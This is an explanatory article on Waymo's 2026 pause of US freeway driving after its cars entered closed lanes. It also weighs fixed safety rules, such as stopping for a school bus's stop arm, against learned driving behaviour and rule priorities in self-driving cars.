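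News reports disagree about whether three cars entered the closure near Burlingame before or after Waymo's latest correction, a software update of 6 November. Sataua and Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, date the event to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits Rivers's report of three cars on 9 November.

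The restriction works because freeways are on every map, so the car can avoid them without having to recognise anything. The cars handle closed lanes badly, but closures move from night to night and are not always on a map. Waymo therefore had to give up all freeway driving to reliably avoid a small number of closures.

Waymo's pause on US freeway driving makes some trips much longer. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. A 15-mile trip that takes 15 minutes at 60 mph takes 36 minutes on city streets at 25 mph, and some passengers will choose another way to travel. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

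The restriction also solves only part of the problem. City streets have construction zones and police officers too, and one of Waymo's two November recalls concerned officers directing traffic at intersections. Hogan points out that the restriction can itself create a conflict. If police divert traffic onto a freeway that the car may not use, the car would have to disobey either the officer or its own restriction.

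A limit can also slow learning, because cars that never encounter closed lanes send back no recordings of them. Waymo has avoided some of this slowdown by continuing to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The specialists' driving also shows what the car should have done, which a driverless car's recordings do not.

### Fixed rules and learned behaviour

For a known hazard, engineers can write a rule, such as "never pass an extended stop arm". A rule needs no training examples, anyone can read and test it, and later training won't erase it. Simple rules may also work in unfamiliar scenes. Filos and colleagues point out that strategies such as staying in lane and avoiding other road users carry over to new scenes, while end-to-end networks can pick up misleading patterns.

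But the rule works only if the software detects the extended arm. If it does so in 99.9% of encounters and always applies the rule correctly, a fleet that meets 100 stopped buses a week would still pass one about every ten weeks. A learned planner might have stopped anyway in response to children or a line of waiting cars, but the rule uses only the evidence written into it.

The exact wording of the instruction also matters. A car told to "wait while you can see the arm" can drive on as soon as a passing lorry blocks its view. Changing the instruction to "wait until you have seen the arm fold back" prevents this, but the car could then wait indefinitely if the arm is broken or the bus stays hidden. It would have to ask a person, with the risks that involves.

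A rule must also take priority over the others that apply at the same time. Incorrect priorities contributed to Waymo's cars passing school buses in 2025 and entering closed lanes in spring 2026. In some of the closed-lane incidents the cars missed the closure, and in others they prioritized avoiding other hazards, so a rule against entering closed lanes would have needed both better perception and a higher priority.

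Safety rules cannot all have the highest priority, because they conflict and have exceptions. In most states, a driver on the opposite side of a divided highway does not have to stop for a school bus. A police officer may wave traffic past a bus that has broken down with its stop arm out. The vehicle needs a rule for each exception and must recognize when it applies, and some exceptions are rarer than the hazard itself.

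Learned behaviour copes better with such variety because a network can weigh many weak clues that nobody has listed. But it is harder to check, and the network may have learned the wrong clue. Learned behaviour and fixed rules can work together if a learned planner proposes a path and the rules can reject it. In this design, a car already stopped at a bus stays stopped by default until the system is confident enough that it is safe to go, even if it cannot tell why the bus has stopped.
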